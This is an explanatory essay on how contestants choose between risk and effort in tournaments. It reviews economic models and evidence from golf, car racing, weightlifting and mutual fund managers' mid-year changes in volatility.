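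Contestants of equal ability may still want the prize to different degrees. Kräkel found that if noise has no upper limit, the less motivated contestant can do no better than choose infinite noise. Winning then becomes a coin toss and neither contestant works at all. One such contestant is enough to cause the collapse in effort that Hvide found between equals. Under one common way of modelling attitudes to risk, the more risk-averse contestant is the less motivated one, and so the one who chooses infinite noise. The result need not hold if contestants can choose only between two moderate levels of noise. The less motivated contestant may then prefer the lower level, because more noise can sometimes raise the rival's effort by more than their own.

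Overconfidence can also affect both risk and effort. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto model two equally able contestants who each overestimate their own output by the same amount, λ. Each therefore thinks it is the favourite and has a lead to protect. When λ is small, both still choose high risk, and they work slightly less because each thinks it can relax. When λ is larger, both choose low risk so that bad luck won't erase the lead they think they have. Effort then has more influence on who wins, so both work harder.

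In the worked example, contestants choose a noise standard deviation of 2 or 4. They switch to the lower one when λ reaches roughly 0.95, and by the formula their effort then jumps from about 0.7 to about 1.4. Effort declines as λ grows further, and once λ passes 3.3 it is lower than that of contestants who judge themselves accurately. An employer therefore gains from moderate overconfidence but loses from extreme overconfidence. If only one of the two contestants is overconfident, that contestant works less than its rival and wins less often.

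This is theory, without data on real contestants. The switching points depend on bell-curve noise and a particular cost of effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto state that their results hold when contestants choose risk and effort at the same time. That seems wrong for contestants without the bias, because secretly switching to the safer method raises a contestant's payoff in the model for the same reason that it gained 7 cents above.

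### Golf scores and car races

Firms use tournaments most where they can't measure what each person produces, so researchers have turned to laboratories and sport for evidence on effort. *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) describes a 1987 experiment by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt with 225 paid undergraduates. The results gave tournament theory mixed support, and students for whom effort was more expensive worked harder than predicted.

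Ehrenberg and Bognanno compared players' scores across 39 tournaments on the 1984 US men's professional golf tour, adjusting for the difficulty of the course, the weather, each player's ability and the strength of the field. The prize money was split in almost the same way at every tournament, with 18% going to the winner, but the total ranged from about $200,000 to $800,000. An extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with 1.1 fewer strokes per player over four rounds (lower scores are better in golf). Almost all of the gain came in the last two rounds, which they thought might be because tired players find it harder to concentrate.

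They also looked at the last round, where moving up from third place to second is worth 4% of the prize money and moving up from 23rd to 22nd only 0.1%. Players who stood to gain an unusually large amount scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes better in that round. This held only for "exempt" players, whose recent wins guaranteed them entry to the next season's tournaments. Other players also had to think about qualifying for the next season, so the day's prize money may not have reflected everything at stake for them.

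The effect of total prize money on exempt players held up in a stricter analysis that allowed for unmeasured conditions shared by everyone in a tournament, but the effect on other players did not. The last-round results are more fragile because they depend on predicting a player's position after three rounds from factors such as ability and the course, and many of the estimates change sign if the analysis uses the actual position instead. *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990), by the same two economists, found the same two patterns on the 1987 European tour.

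More effort should produce better average scores, and a golfer who merely became more erratic wouldn't improve on average. But the study can't separate effort from risk. Golfers can aim for the middle of the fairway or try to cut a corner, and some risky shots save strokes on average, so bolder shots could improve scores without extra effort. Ehrenberg and Bognanno acknowledged leaving this choice out of their analysis, and they didn't test whether scores also became more spread out. Melton and Zorn later reported that golfers' risk-taking fits tournament theory, which makes it more likely that the better scores reflect both effort and risk-taking.

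Golf also provides evidence on very unequal contests. Slate reported a study by the economist Jennifer Brown of more than 20,000 rounds played between 2002 and 2006, in which other players scored worse when Tiger Woods took part. The theory predicts this if a strong favourite makes effort less worthwhile, but scores would also get worse if his rivals took risks that usually failed.

In car racing, researchers can measure performance and, roughly, risk. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 44 drivers in 28 races of the 1990 season of NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. They defined the prize spread as the average prize for the top 20 finishers minus the average for everyone else. The spread ranged from roughly $8,000 to $22,000. They measured performance by each driver's finishing position, adjusted for how fast the race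 was. Drivers did better by about one place for every extra $1,000 of spread, but above the average spread of $11,400, a larger spread made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence of effort. One driver can gain a place only if another loses it, so a bigger prize can't improve the average position in a race. Most of the measured effect must therefore come from the adjustment for speed, and races on faster tracks may offer more money. Becker and Huselid controlled for track length, which partly accounts for this.

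They also studied a second series that measured performance in miles per hour. There, an extra $1,000 in the prize gap between the top five and the rest was associated with speeds about 1.9 miles per hour higher. Speed is a better measure, but the data cover only 24 teams on courses of differing speed, and a driver can go faster by taking more risk as well as by trying harder.

Becker and Huselid measured risk by the number of laps that NASCAR drivers had to complete at reduced speed after accidents or debris. Over most of the range, these caution laps became fewer as the prize spread grew. Once the spread was more than one standard deviation above the average, each additional $1,000 was associated with over 10% more caution laps. Taken at face value, larger spreads improved driving up to a point and then caused more crashes. But all except three of the races had spreads between $8,000 and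 $13,000, so the evidence for the rise in crashes comes from three races. The rise also becomes much weaker when the analysis includes the Daytona race, which Becker and Huselid had left out because its prize money was so much larger.

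## Who gambles, the contestant ahead or the one behind?

Racing drivers and golfers can usually see who is winning and change tactics before the end. People commonly expect the contestant behind to gamble, having nothing to lose, and the one ahead to play safe. An old betting problem supports part of this view.

### Bold play

A player holds 10 dollars and must reach 20. She wins or loses the amount she stakes on each bet, and stops when she has 20 dollars or nothing. She can stake all 10 at once or bet one dollar at a time. If each bet wins 45% of the time, the single bet succeeds 45% of the time and one-dollar bets succeed about 12% of the time. If each bet wins 55% of the time, those figures become 55% and about 88%.

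At 45%, every dollar staked loses 10 cents on average. The single bet stakes 10 dollars and so costs the player 1 dollar on average. One-dollar bets go on for about 76 rounds on average and cost her 7.60 dollars. At 55%, every dollar staked gains 10 cents, so the long series of small bets works in her favour. At exactly 50%, both methods succeed half the time. In general, if a bet wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q*, one-dollar bets take a player from *x* dollars to *a* dollars with probability

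[(*q*/*p*)ˣ − 1] / [(*q*/*p*)ᵃ − 1],

as long as *p* and *q* differ.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage used "bold play" to mean staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is smaller. *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist's exposition of their work, shows that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the player. When the odds favour her and there is a minimum bet, no strategy beats betting the minimum every time. The table gives her chance of reaching 20 dollars from three starting points.

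| Dollars held | Bold play, bets win 45% | One-dollar bets, bets win 45% | Bold play, bets win 55% | One-dollar bets, bets win 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 3% | 30% | 65% |
| 10 | 45% | 12% | 55% | 88% |
| 15 | 70% | 35% | 80% | 97% |

The right choice here depends on the odds, not on how far the player is from the target. Bold play is better at bad odds, even for a player who already holds 15 dollars, and small bets are better at good odds, even for a player who holds only 5. Odds and distance are easy to confuse because a weak contestant tends to have poor odds and to be behind as well.

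When there is a deadline, how much risk a player should take depends on how far she is from her goal. A player who needs 10 more dollars and has time for five bets can't reach her goal with one-dollar bets, however good her odds. By the same reasoning, a firm whose AI agent is worse than its rivals' at most tasks may do best to stake a contest on one long shot. A firm with the better agent would prefer a contest decided by many small tasks, unless it has fallen behind and time is short.

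### Leaders and laggards

The player in the betting problem has a fixed target, but in most contests the target is a rival who also chooses how much risk to take. In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) modelled an endless race in which each player repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. He gave sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the low-variance option and the laggard the high-variance one. The two-firm model in the earlier *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also predicts that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path.

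A companion paper by Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows the reasoning in a slightly different race. Two laboratories each spend a fixed budget and choose between two lines of research. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same line, and their results are independent if they choose different ones. They divide a fixed total profit according to the gap between them, and a leader who is far enough ahead takes all of it.

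Such a leader can't earn any more and can only be caught, so it wants to work on the same line as the laggard, which keeps the gap unchanged. The laggard earns nothing and can only improve, so it wants to work on a different line, which could change the gap. If both lines are equally promising, each laboratory picks one at random, because its rival could exploit a predictable choice.

Now suppose one line succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both laboratories take the better line, the gap never changes. If the laggard takes the worse line while the leader takes the better one, the gap shrinks with probability 22.5% and grows with probability 27.5%. The laggard gets a chance to catch up, but on average it falls further behind. Cabral proved that when one line is slightly better, the leader chooses it more often than the laggard, so the gap tends to grow. When one line is much better,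 both laboratories choose it.

The main result applies only when the leader is far ahead, and Cabral noted that the gap can shrink on average when the two players are closer. He also thought it was important that the model has only two players, and compared it to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader should "cover" the other by copying its moves. With more boats, the leader can't copy all of them, and its best strategy is much harder to work out.

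Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, studied two players whose choices affect how much the gap between them varies but not which way it tends to move. They found that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Both may take risks when neither is too far ahead, unless they are dividing a fixed total, in which case extra variance that helps one hurts the other. Suppose that two tied firms undercut each other's prices and earn 20 each, while a firm that pulls ahead earns 70 and its rival nothing. A gamble that is equally likely to put either firm ahead is worth 35 on average to each, so both want it. In markets where one dominant firm earns much more than two equal firms combined, gambling may therefore be most common early on, when nobody is behind.

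The leader may also gamble if its gamble would probably succeed or fail together with the laggard's. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that when two contestants choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy, the choice depends on the correlation between the two risky outcomes and the size of any lead.

A short calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose that the safe strategy adds no luck and that the risky one adds luck with variance σ² and an average of zero. If only the laggard gambles, the gap between them has variance σ². If both gamble, and their luck has correlation ρ, it has variance

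2σ²(1 − ρ).

If ρ is below one half, the leader makes the gap less variable by playing safe, and only the laggard gambles, as one would expect. If ρ is above one half, the leader protects its lead better by gambling when the laggard does. The laggard would then rather play safe, the leader would follow, and the laggard would want to gamble again, so no pair of choices is stable, as with the two laboratories. When two firms' agents share an underlying model, the leading firm may therefore protect its lead by letting its agent try whatever the other firm's agent tries.

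In Nieken and Sliwka's own laboratory experiment, subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted. But Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all, and in the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of subjects did so in the first rounds. Most of the others took more risk as the game went on. The previous winner's choice strongly affected how much risk the rest took in the next round. Risk-taking fell when the experimenters stopped showing subjects what winners had done, or reduced the number of contestants. People may therefore gamble because the last winner did, whether they are ahead or behind.

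### Contests meant to find the ablest

Employers and clients often run contests to find out who is best, and gambling by weaker contestants makes the result less informative. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models contestants who are either able or less able. Contestants know their own ability and what share of the pool is able, but not the ability of their rivals. If everyone plays safe, an able contestant always beats a less able one. In one example, a gamble produces the best possible result 25% of the time for an able contestant and 20% of the time for a less able one, and the worst possible result otherwise.

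Suppose two contestants are drawn from a pool in which 59% are able. A less able contestant that plays safe can win only against another less able one, and then only half the time, so its chance is 20.5%. That is slightly better than gambling, so everyone plays safe, and the winner is able 83% of the time. If the able share rises to 61%, playing safe gives a less able contestant only a 19.5% chance, so it gambles. The winner is then able about 75% of the time, even though the pool has improved, compared with 85% if nobody could gamble.

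Adding contestants can have the same effect. If half the pool is able, an able contestant wins 75% of the time when there are two contestants. With three, the less able start to gamble and the figure falls to 66.5%. (Hvide and Kristiansen print 48.5%, which looks like an error, since their formulas for each contestant's chance of winning give 66.5%.) With an unlimited number, everyone gambles and the figure is 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from drawing a name at random.

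Hvide and Kristiansen got similar results from simulations with three levels of ability and performance that followed a bell curve. With two contestants, the weakest type always gambled and the strongest always played safe. The middle type gambled unless it was unlikely to meet a stronger rival. The examples depend on particular numbers, and a better or larger pool often does produce a better winner. Still, a client that uses one contest to choose a firm for years of later work may learn less from fifty entrants than from two or three.

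### Weightlifters

In most sports it is hard to tell a risky attempt from a poor one, but weightlifters announce the weight before they try to lift it. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest success in each counts towards the total. A heavier bar adds more to the total if the attempt succeeds, but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used the announced weight as their measure of risk.

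The data cover 3,763 athletes and 41,550 observations from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. An athlete's interim rank (their position partway through the contest) moved by 6.4 places on average within one competition. The researchers could therefore compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day, which controls for differences in talent and training.

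Athletes announced heavier weights the further behind they were, down to sixth place, where they attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than when they were leading, or half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates put the difference at about 0.9 kilograms. Below sixth place the announced weight fell, and somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the method, it no longer differed from the leader's. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this fall to athletes far down the ranking having little hope of catching the leaders. By contrast, Tsetlin and colleagues advise contestants in a weak position to maximise variability, which would have meant these athletes taking the most risk.

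The prizes help explain the pattern near the top. Only the first three athletes win medals, and most of the fame goes to the winner. The differences between neighbouring places were largest between first and second, at about 0.4 kilograms, and between third and fourth, at about 0.24. Athletes with a rival just above them and nobody close below attempted 1.2 kilograms more than those with close rivals on both sides. Athletes with a rival just below them and nobody close above attempted 1.2 kilograms less.

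Each additional kilogram reduced the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the sixth-placed athlete's extra 1.8 kilograms lowered it by only about two points.

The leaders also failed more often than their choice of weight would explain. At the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the likely cause. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the European Championships, and about 14 points lower when many rivals were within 10 kilograms. Allowing for tiredness did not change the result.

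This finding is less secure than the one about announced weights. A simple comparison shows no clear link between rank and success. Comparing each athlete only with themselves on the same day gives a gap of about 20 points, and correcting for the influence of earlier lifts on rank roughly halves it. The researchers inferred pressure by ruling out other causes rather than measuring it. If pressure is the cause, it may not affect an AI agent, although it could affect the people who decide how the agent competes.

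### Threats from behind

A contestant near the top may also take risks to hold off rivals who are about to overtake. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied NASCAR races and argue that a driver takes more risk as the number of rivals capable of overtaking grows, which they call crowding from below. The biathletes in Gürtler and colleagues' study likewise skied faster when rivals were close, whether ahead or behind.

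The management scholar Greve describes a similar case from Formula One, a 2018 study co-written by Bothner in which drivers of similar age and status were especially likely to collide. Collisions were also more common among drivers high in the rankings and near the end of the season, when the stakes were highest. This evidence is weaker than the weightlifting data in one respect, because cars that run close together collide more often even if nobody drives more boldly.

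When a contest eliminates its weakest members, those near the cut take the most risks. Waddell (2017), in *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination*, found that athletes performed better when they were at risk of elimination, and attributed 23% of the improvement to greater risk-taking. The effects were strongest among those closest to elimination and among less able athletes. On average, these risks improved performance, unlike the gambles in most of the models.

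Across these sports, a contestant's distance from the nearest valuable place seems to predict risk-taking better than whether they are ahead or behind. An athlete in fourth place, unlike one in eighteenth, has a medal within reach. Genakos and Pagliero cite earlier studies in which mutual funds with poor mid-year results went on to take more risk, which fits the common intuition that those behind gamble. When there are many rivals, though, contestants may take risks without first falling behind. In the model in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, every manager begins the contest at maximum risk.

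## Do mutual fund managers gamble for rank?

Thousands of mutual funds report their returns, and their annual contest ends on the same day. Researchers can measure a fund's risk by its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns. Since the 1990s, they have used this data to test whether managers who are behind at mid-year gamble to catch up. They still disagree about the answer, partly because they have no agreed way to measure gambling.

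### Fees, flows and bonuses

The typical fee is 0.25% to 0.6% of a fund's assets, according to *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks, who co-wrote the 1996 fund study. The fee is not based directly on rank, but rank affects how much money a fund attracts. Chevalier and Ellison (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that money flows heavily into last year's best funds, while poor funds lose comparatively little.

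*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* finds the same pattern in more recent data on American share funds, from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top 5% of their category grew by nearly 12% over the following year, not counting investment returns, and the rise in inflows was steepest among the top fifth.

Suppose a fund has 1 billion dollars in assets and charges 0.5% a year, which earns its management company 5 million dollars. A top finish that brings in 12% more money adds 600,000 dollars to the company's annual fees, and a bottom finish that drives away 2% of the money reduces them by 100,000 dollars. A gamble with an even chance of either finish therefore raises annual fees by 250,000 dollars on average, compared with a middling finish that leaves the assets unchanged.

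That gain depends on the flows being convex. If a bottom finish drove away 12%, the gamble would gain nothing on average. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan report in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts* that Spiegel and Zhang found in 2013 that flows rise in a straight line with performance when the relation is estimated properly. The figures for 1999 to 2022 don't settle whether flows are convex, because they are simple averages of percentage growth for groups of funds. The incentive that started this research may therefore be weaker than first thought, or absent.

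Brown and Starks described a typical bonus for the managers who pick the investments as 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50% for the second quarter and nothing below the median. A manager on course to finish just below the median would get no bonus, but if she could make her final place completely random, her bonus would average 37.5% of salary. The same gamble would lower the average bonus of a manager on course for the second quarter, who would otherwise collect 50%.

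### The volatility-ratio test

Brown and colleagues tested for such gambles by dividing each fund's volatility in the later part of the year by its volatility in the earlier part, which ran from January to July in their main test. They called a fund a loser if its return in the earlier part was below the median, and a winner otherwise. They then counted the losers and winners with volatility ratios above and below the median. If mid-year rank had no effect on risk, each of these four groups would hold 25% of the funds.

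The tests covered the 12 years from 1980 to 1991. Over the whole period, losers with a high ratio made up more than 25% of funds, a statistically significant difference. *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking* (Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, 2001) reports that their share rose from 22.43% in 1980–82 to 31.22% in 1989–91, so in the last three years about 62% of losers had a high ratio, compared with 38% of winners. The first six years showed no effect, or a slight one in the opposite direction. Brown and colleagues attributed the change to the growth of the industry and closer attention from investors.

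The test counts funds and ignores the size of the change, so a fund that barely raised its volatility counts as much as one that doubled it. To judge whether the count could be due to chance, researchers calculate

*Q* = 16*N*(*f* − 0.25)²,

where *N* is the number of funds and *f* is the share that are losers with a high ratio. A *Q* above 3.84 rules out chance at the usual 5% level. With 334 funds, a share of about 27.7% is enough.

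### Daily returns and fund holdings

In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. An earlier version of his study, which covered 230 funds from 1985 to 1995, reproduced the original result when he combined the same daily returns into monthly returns, so his sample did not cause the difference.

Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so a volatility estimate based on them is very rough. Busse found that it is also biased, because a fund's daily returns are correlated. Suppose each day's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's and none with earlier days. Volatility over a month of 21 trading days is then about 9% higher than if daily returns were uncorrelated, even though daily volatility is the same. If this correlation appears halfway through the year, the volatility estimated from monthly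 returns rises even though no manager chose to take more risk.

Goriaev and colleagues also found that the formula for *Q* wrongly treats each fund as independent evidence. Funds often hold similar shares and tend to move together even after allowing for the market. If 334 funds carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, *f* would have to reach about 34% to rule out chance.

One study applied the original test to 811 American growth funds from 1976 to 1994. Losers with a high ratio were significantly over-represented in each of the five years from 1987 to 1991, and significantly under-represented in four other years. The researchers then simulated fund returns 10,000 times with realistic correlations and no gambling, to see how often such results would arise by chance. Only one of the 19 years still looked unusual, which is about what a 5% test would produce if no managers were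 gambling.

Measuring risk from a fund's investments avoids some of these problems. In their data on 449 funds, Chevalier and Ellison found that losers took less additional risk than winners when risk was measured from monthly returns, but more when it was measured from the shares the funds held.

In *The effect of holdings data frequency on conclusions about mutual fund management*, Elton, Gruber and colleagues (2009) used monthly lists of the investments of 215 funds between 1994 and 2005 to calculate how volatile each month's portfolio would have been over the previous three years. This time the winners raised their risk. About 62% of them had a high ratio of late-year to earlier volatility, compared with 38% of losers, almost the exact reverse of the 1989–91 result. The changes were modest. Volatility in the last five months of the year was 0.95 times its earlier level among the worst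 tenth of funds and 1.03 times among the best tenth.

The 215 funds were among the minority that chose to report their holdings every month. Elton and colleagues found no difference in performance between them and 2,150 funds that reported quarterly, so the selection may not matter much. A bigger difficulty is that a winning fund's measured risk can rise without any trades. If its lead comes from a few volatile shares, those shares become a larger part of the portfolio as they rise.

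### When winners should gamble

Researchers who found that winners took more risk usually concluded that funds weren't behaving as if in a tournament. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, disputed this with a model in which a tournament makes winners gamble. Each manager divides a fund between a risky share and a safe bond, without borrowing or short selling. New money is a convex function of how far the fund finishes above or below the industry average, so a manager who cares only about average earnings wants the gap between the fund and the industry to vary as much as possible.

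Suppose 45% of funds stand at 110 at mid-year and the other 55% at 90, and the share will rise or fall by 20%. If the winners all buy the share and the losers all buy the bond, the industry average ends at 108.9 or 89.1, a swing of about 20 points. A winner ends at 132 or 88, so its gap to the average changes by 24 points, compared with 20 if it bought the bond. A loser's gap changes by 20 points with the bond, compared with 16 if it bought the share. Each type therefore does better with its own choice, because that choice changes its gap more, and the winners hold the riskier portfolios.

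In this model, the winning managers gamble because the same percentage change alters a larger fund's value by more, and because all managers gamble on the same stock. Managers who are risk-averse enough choose almost the same portfolio whatever their rank.

A tournament can therefore lead either losers or winners to take more risk, depending on what risks are available, so the direction of the effect is a poor test of whether managers compete for rank. A better test needs a prediction about which funds change their risk, by how much and when.

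### A tournament effect without any gamblers

The volatility-ratio test can also wrongly indicate that losing managers gambled when no one changed their portfolio. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, called this a sorting bias. Suppose eight managers keep their portfolios unchanged all year, and each fund normally has a volatility of 15%. In the first half, funds A to D are by chance more volatile than usual and funds E to H less volatile. In the second half, all eight return to 15%.

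| Fund | Volatility, first half | Volatility, second half | Ratio | First-half return if the market rises | First-half return if the market falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 15% | 0.83 | 14% | −14% |
| B | 18% | 15% | 0.83 | 13% | −13% |
| C | 18% | 15% | 0.83 | 12% | −12% |
| D | 18% | 15% | 0.83 | 7% | −7% |
| E | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 9% | −9% |
| F | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 8% | −8% |
| G | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 6% | −6% |
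| H | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | 5% | −5% |

In a rising market, the funds that move most tend to gain most, so the winners are A, B, C and E. The losers are D, F, G and H, and all but D have a high ratio. High-ratio losers therefore make up 37.5% of all the funds instead of 25%, which looks like losers gambling to catch up. In a falling market, the losers are A, B, C and E, and only E has a high ratio. The share drops to 12.5%, so the winners seem to be gambling.

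Schwarz argued that this bias explains why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for it, he found that losers raised their risk in the second half of the year, whether or not the market had risen in the first.

Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, came to a more sceptical conclusion. They studied 5,565 American share funds from 1991 to 2010 and calculated how volatile each portfolio would have been if the manager had not traded, to separate the effect of trading from changes in the volatility of the shares already held. Changes in the volatility of these untraded portfolios accounted for about 66% of the variation in how funds' volatility changed between the two halves of the year.

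A portfolio the manager leaves unchanged can produce a tournament effect, because shares that have fallen tend to become more volatile. Karoui and Meier found a stronger link between poor returns in the first half of the year and rising volatility among individual shares than among funds. Index funds, which follow a published list of shares and have little room to gamble, gave similar results to actively managed funds.

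Among the actively managed funds, moving up by a tenth of the ranking was associated with a fall in volatility of only 0.06 percentage points. Winners raised their risk relative to losers in the 1990s, and losers raised theirs relative to winners in the 2000s. Once the researchers removed the changes that would have happened without any trading, mid-year rank no longer predicted a fund's change in risk in either decade. Managers who had rebalanced their portfolios in the first half of the year later changed their risk in the direction that tournament theory predicts, but the effect was small. If a manager notices that the portfolio has become riskier and decides to leave it alone, this method would not count that as a choice.

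### Locking in a lead

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* models funds that compete for a single prize, face no penalty for extra risk, and all start at maximum risk. It predicts that only the leader will ever change its risk level, and that a leader with more than one rival will cut its risk only if its lead is large.

Whether taking risk helps a leader depends on the size of its lead. Suppose a leader faces nine rivals who are level with one another, and each rival's second-half return has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the leader is 5 points ahead and takes no further risk, it wins 21% of the time, because at least one rival usually makes up the gap. If it takes the same risk as the others, it wins 34% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, it wins 81% of the time if it takes no further risk and 67% if it takes the same risk as the others.

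The study tested this on 24 years of daily returns, with a separate contest each year for each of 12 categories of fund. It defined leaders as the top fifth of each category at the end of June and trailers as the bottom fifth. Volatility fell from the first half of the year to the second for the typical fund in the middle. It fell by 0.421 percentage points more than that for leaders and 0.337 points more for trailers. Both differences are small, since they are annualised and the average fund's volatility was 20%.

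Among leaders, each additional percentage point of lead went with a further cut in volatility of about 0.63 points. In the study's example, a fund 10 points ahead would cut its volatility by 6.31 points, but leads of that size must be unusual, because the median leader was only 1.53 points ahead of the cut-off for the top fifth and the fund at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points ahead. Funds in the top fifth but outside the top tenth hardly changed their risk. The top 5% cut theirs by about 1.9 points from July and by about 2.3 in December, when rivals had little time left to catch up.

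The fall among trailers contradicts the model and raises the problem of sorting again. Funds with unusually volatile first halves are likely to end up at one extreme of the ranking or the other. When their volatility returns to normal, it falls by more than that of funds in the middle, so both leaders and trailers would seem to have become more cautious. The study argues that sorting should affect both ends about equally, whereas the size of the gap mattered much more for leaders than for trailers. The leaders' cuts also grew towards the end of the year, while the trailers' cuts faded. So some leaders probably do lock in their leads. But unlike Karoui and Meier's regressions, the study's main ones don't hold first-half volatility constant, so they probably overstate how cautious both groups became.

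### The fear of dismissal

Managers who are far behind may cut their risk because they fear losing their jobs. A bonus rewards managers at the top of the ranking and takes nothing from those at the bottom, who could however lose a lot by being dismissed. A wider spread of results makes both the bonus and the dismissal more likely.

Suppose a manager is 4 points behind the median at mid-year. She gets a $100,000 bonus if she finishes above the median and loses her job if she finishes more than 10 points below it. If her second-half return, relative to the median, has a standard deviation of 4 points, she gets the bonus 16% of the time and loses her job 7% of the time. If she doubles the standard deviation to 8 points, those chances rise to 31% and 23%. The gamble adds about 15 percentage points to her chance of a bonus and 16 to her chance of dismissal, so it pays only if losing the job would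 cost her less than about $94,000.

In 2009, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele tested how job security affects fund managers' risk-taking. To measure the change in risk that a manager intended, they compared the risk of the shares the fund held at mid-year with the risk it had actually run in the first half. According to Karoui and Meier, the study found that managers of poorly performing funds raised their risk relative to the better performers when jobs were secure. If job security changes over time, that might help explain why studies of different decades reach opposite conclusions.

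The threat of dismissal may have the opposite effect on managers who expect to lose their jobs anyway. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan found that funds with extremely poor results increased their risk, and they cite earlier evidence that managers take more risk before being replaced. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that trailing managers cut their risk more the further behind they were, possibly because the two studies picked out different managers. A manager with a poor year may still be able to save her job by being careful, while one with a disastrous year may be able to save it only by gambling.

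### Convex pay and cautious managers

Even without the threat of dismissal, a convex bonus does not always make a manager take more risk. Extra variance raises the average bonus, by Jensen's inequality, but a steep bonus also makes pay vary more, which a risk-averse manager dislikes.

Suppose a manager's fund is 10 points ahead of its benchmark, the market index her employer measures her against. She can leave the fund as it is or take a gamble that is equally likely to gain 12 points or lose 10. She has a common textbook form of risk aversion, in which doubling her pay would please her as much as halving it would hurt. She therefore values a 50–50 gamble over her pay at the square root of the product of the two possible amounts.

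The first contract pays her 100,000 dollars plus or minus 1,000 for every point above or below the benchmark. Leaving the fund alone gives her 110,000 dollars. The gamble gives her 122,000 or 100,000, which she values at about 110,500, so she takes it. The second contract is convex and pays 100,000 dollars plus 10,000 for every point above the benchmark, with no deduction for points below it. Leaving the fund alone now gives her 200,000 dollars. The gamble gives her 320,000 or 100,000, which she values at about 179,000, so she refuses it.

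If she were instead 2 points behind, the second contract would make her bolder. She would accept even a gamble equally likely to gain 12 points or lose 30, because at worst she would get the 100,000 dollars she expects anyway. Under the first contract she would refuse that gamble.

Economists measure dislike of risk at a given level of pay by a quantity called absolute risk aversion, *A*. If a contract pays *f*(*x*) for a result of *x*, the manager's aversion to risk in *x* is

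*f*′(*x*) × *A*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*″(*x*) / *f*′(*x*).

The second term is the effect of convexity, which makes the manager more willing to gamble wherever the contract curves upwards. The first term can outweigh it, because a steeper contract turns each point of fund performance into more money. In the example, a manager 10 points ahead is on a straight part of the second contract, so the second term is zero. She is about five and a half times as averse to risk per point as she would be under the first contract.

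Carpenter (2000) showed that a manager with a bonus like a call option may choose less volatility than she would with her own money, and that giving her more options can reduce it further. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan report that in her model volatility also grows without limit as the fund approaches bankruptcy. Ross (2004) proved that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse person more willing to take risk. To predict what a bonus will do, an employer therefore needs to know how close the manager is to the threshold, how much she dislikes risk, and how much other pay she receives, because a salary that is large compared with the bonus makes her less afraid to gamble with the bonus.

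### Following the contract

Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan studied managers' contracts, whereas earlier researchers had mostly inferred managers' incentives from the flow of money into funds. Their sample covered 3,265 American share funds, with data from 2000 to 2013. Earlier work they cite found that more than 98% of managers have variable pay, that for more than 79% it depends on beating a stated benchmark, and that missing the benchmark brings no penalty. Some funds disclose that the bonus can reach three times the base salary.

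A manager with such a bonus gains most from extra volatility when her fund is level with its benchmark. Suppose she earns 10,000 dollars for every point above the benchmark, and the fund's return over the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 5 points. An extra point of volatility then adds about 4,000 dollars to her average bonus if she is level, 2,400 if she is 5 points ahead or behind, and 540 if she is 10 points ahead or behind. Risk-taking should therefore peak near the benchmark and fall on both sides, which differs from the usual view that losers gamble and winners play safe.

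The data matched this prediction. Funds close to their benchmark at mid-year raised their risk the most, and the effect was strongest where the manager's contract named a clear benchmark. Funds whose managers had no performance bonus showed no such pattern, and the effect disappeared when the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random. The incentive from investors' flows no longer had a significant effect once they accounted for distance from the benchmark. They matched funds with and without bonuses on other characteristics to support their claim that the contracts caused the difference. But companies choose their contracts, so the funds may still differ in ways the researchers didn't observe. They estimated the cost to investors at about $26 billion a year.

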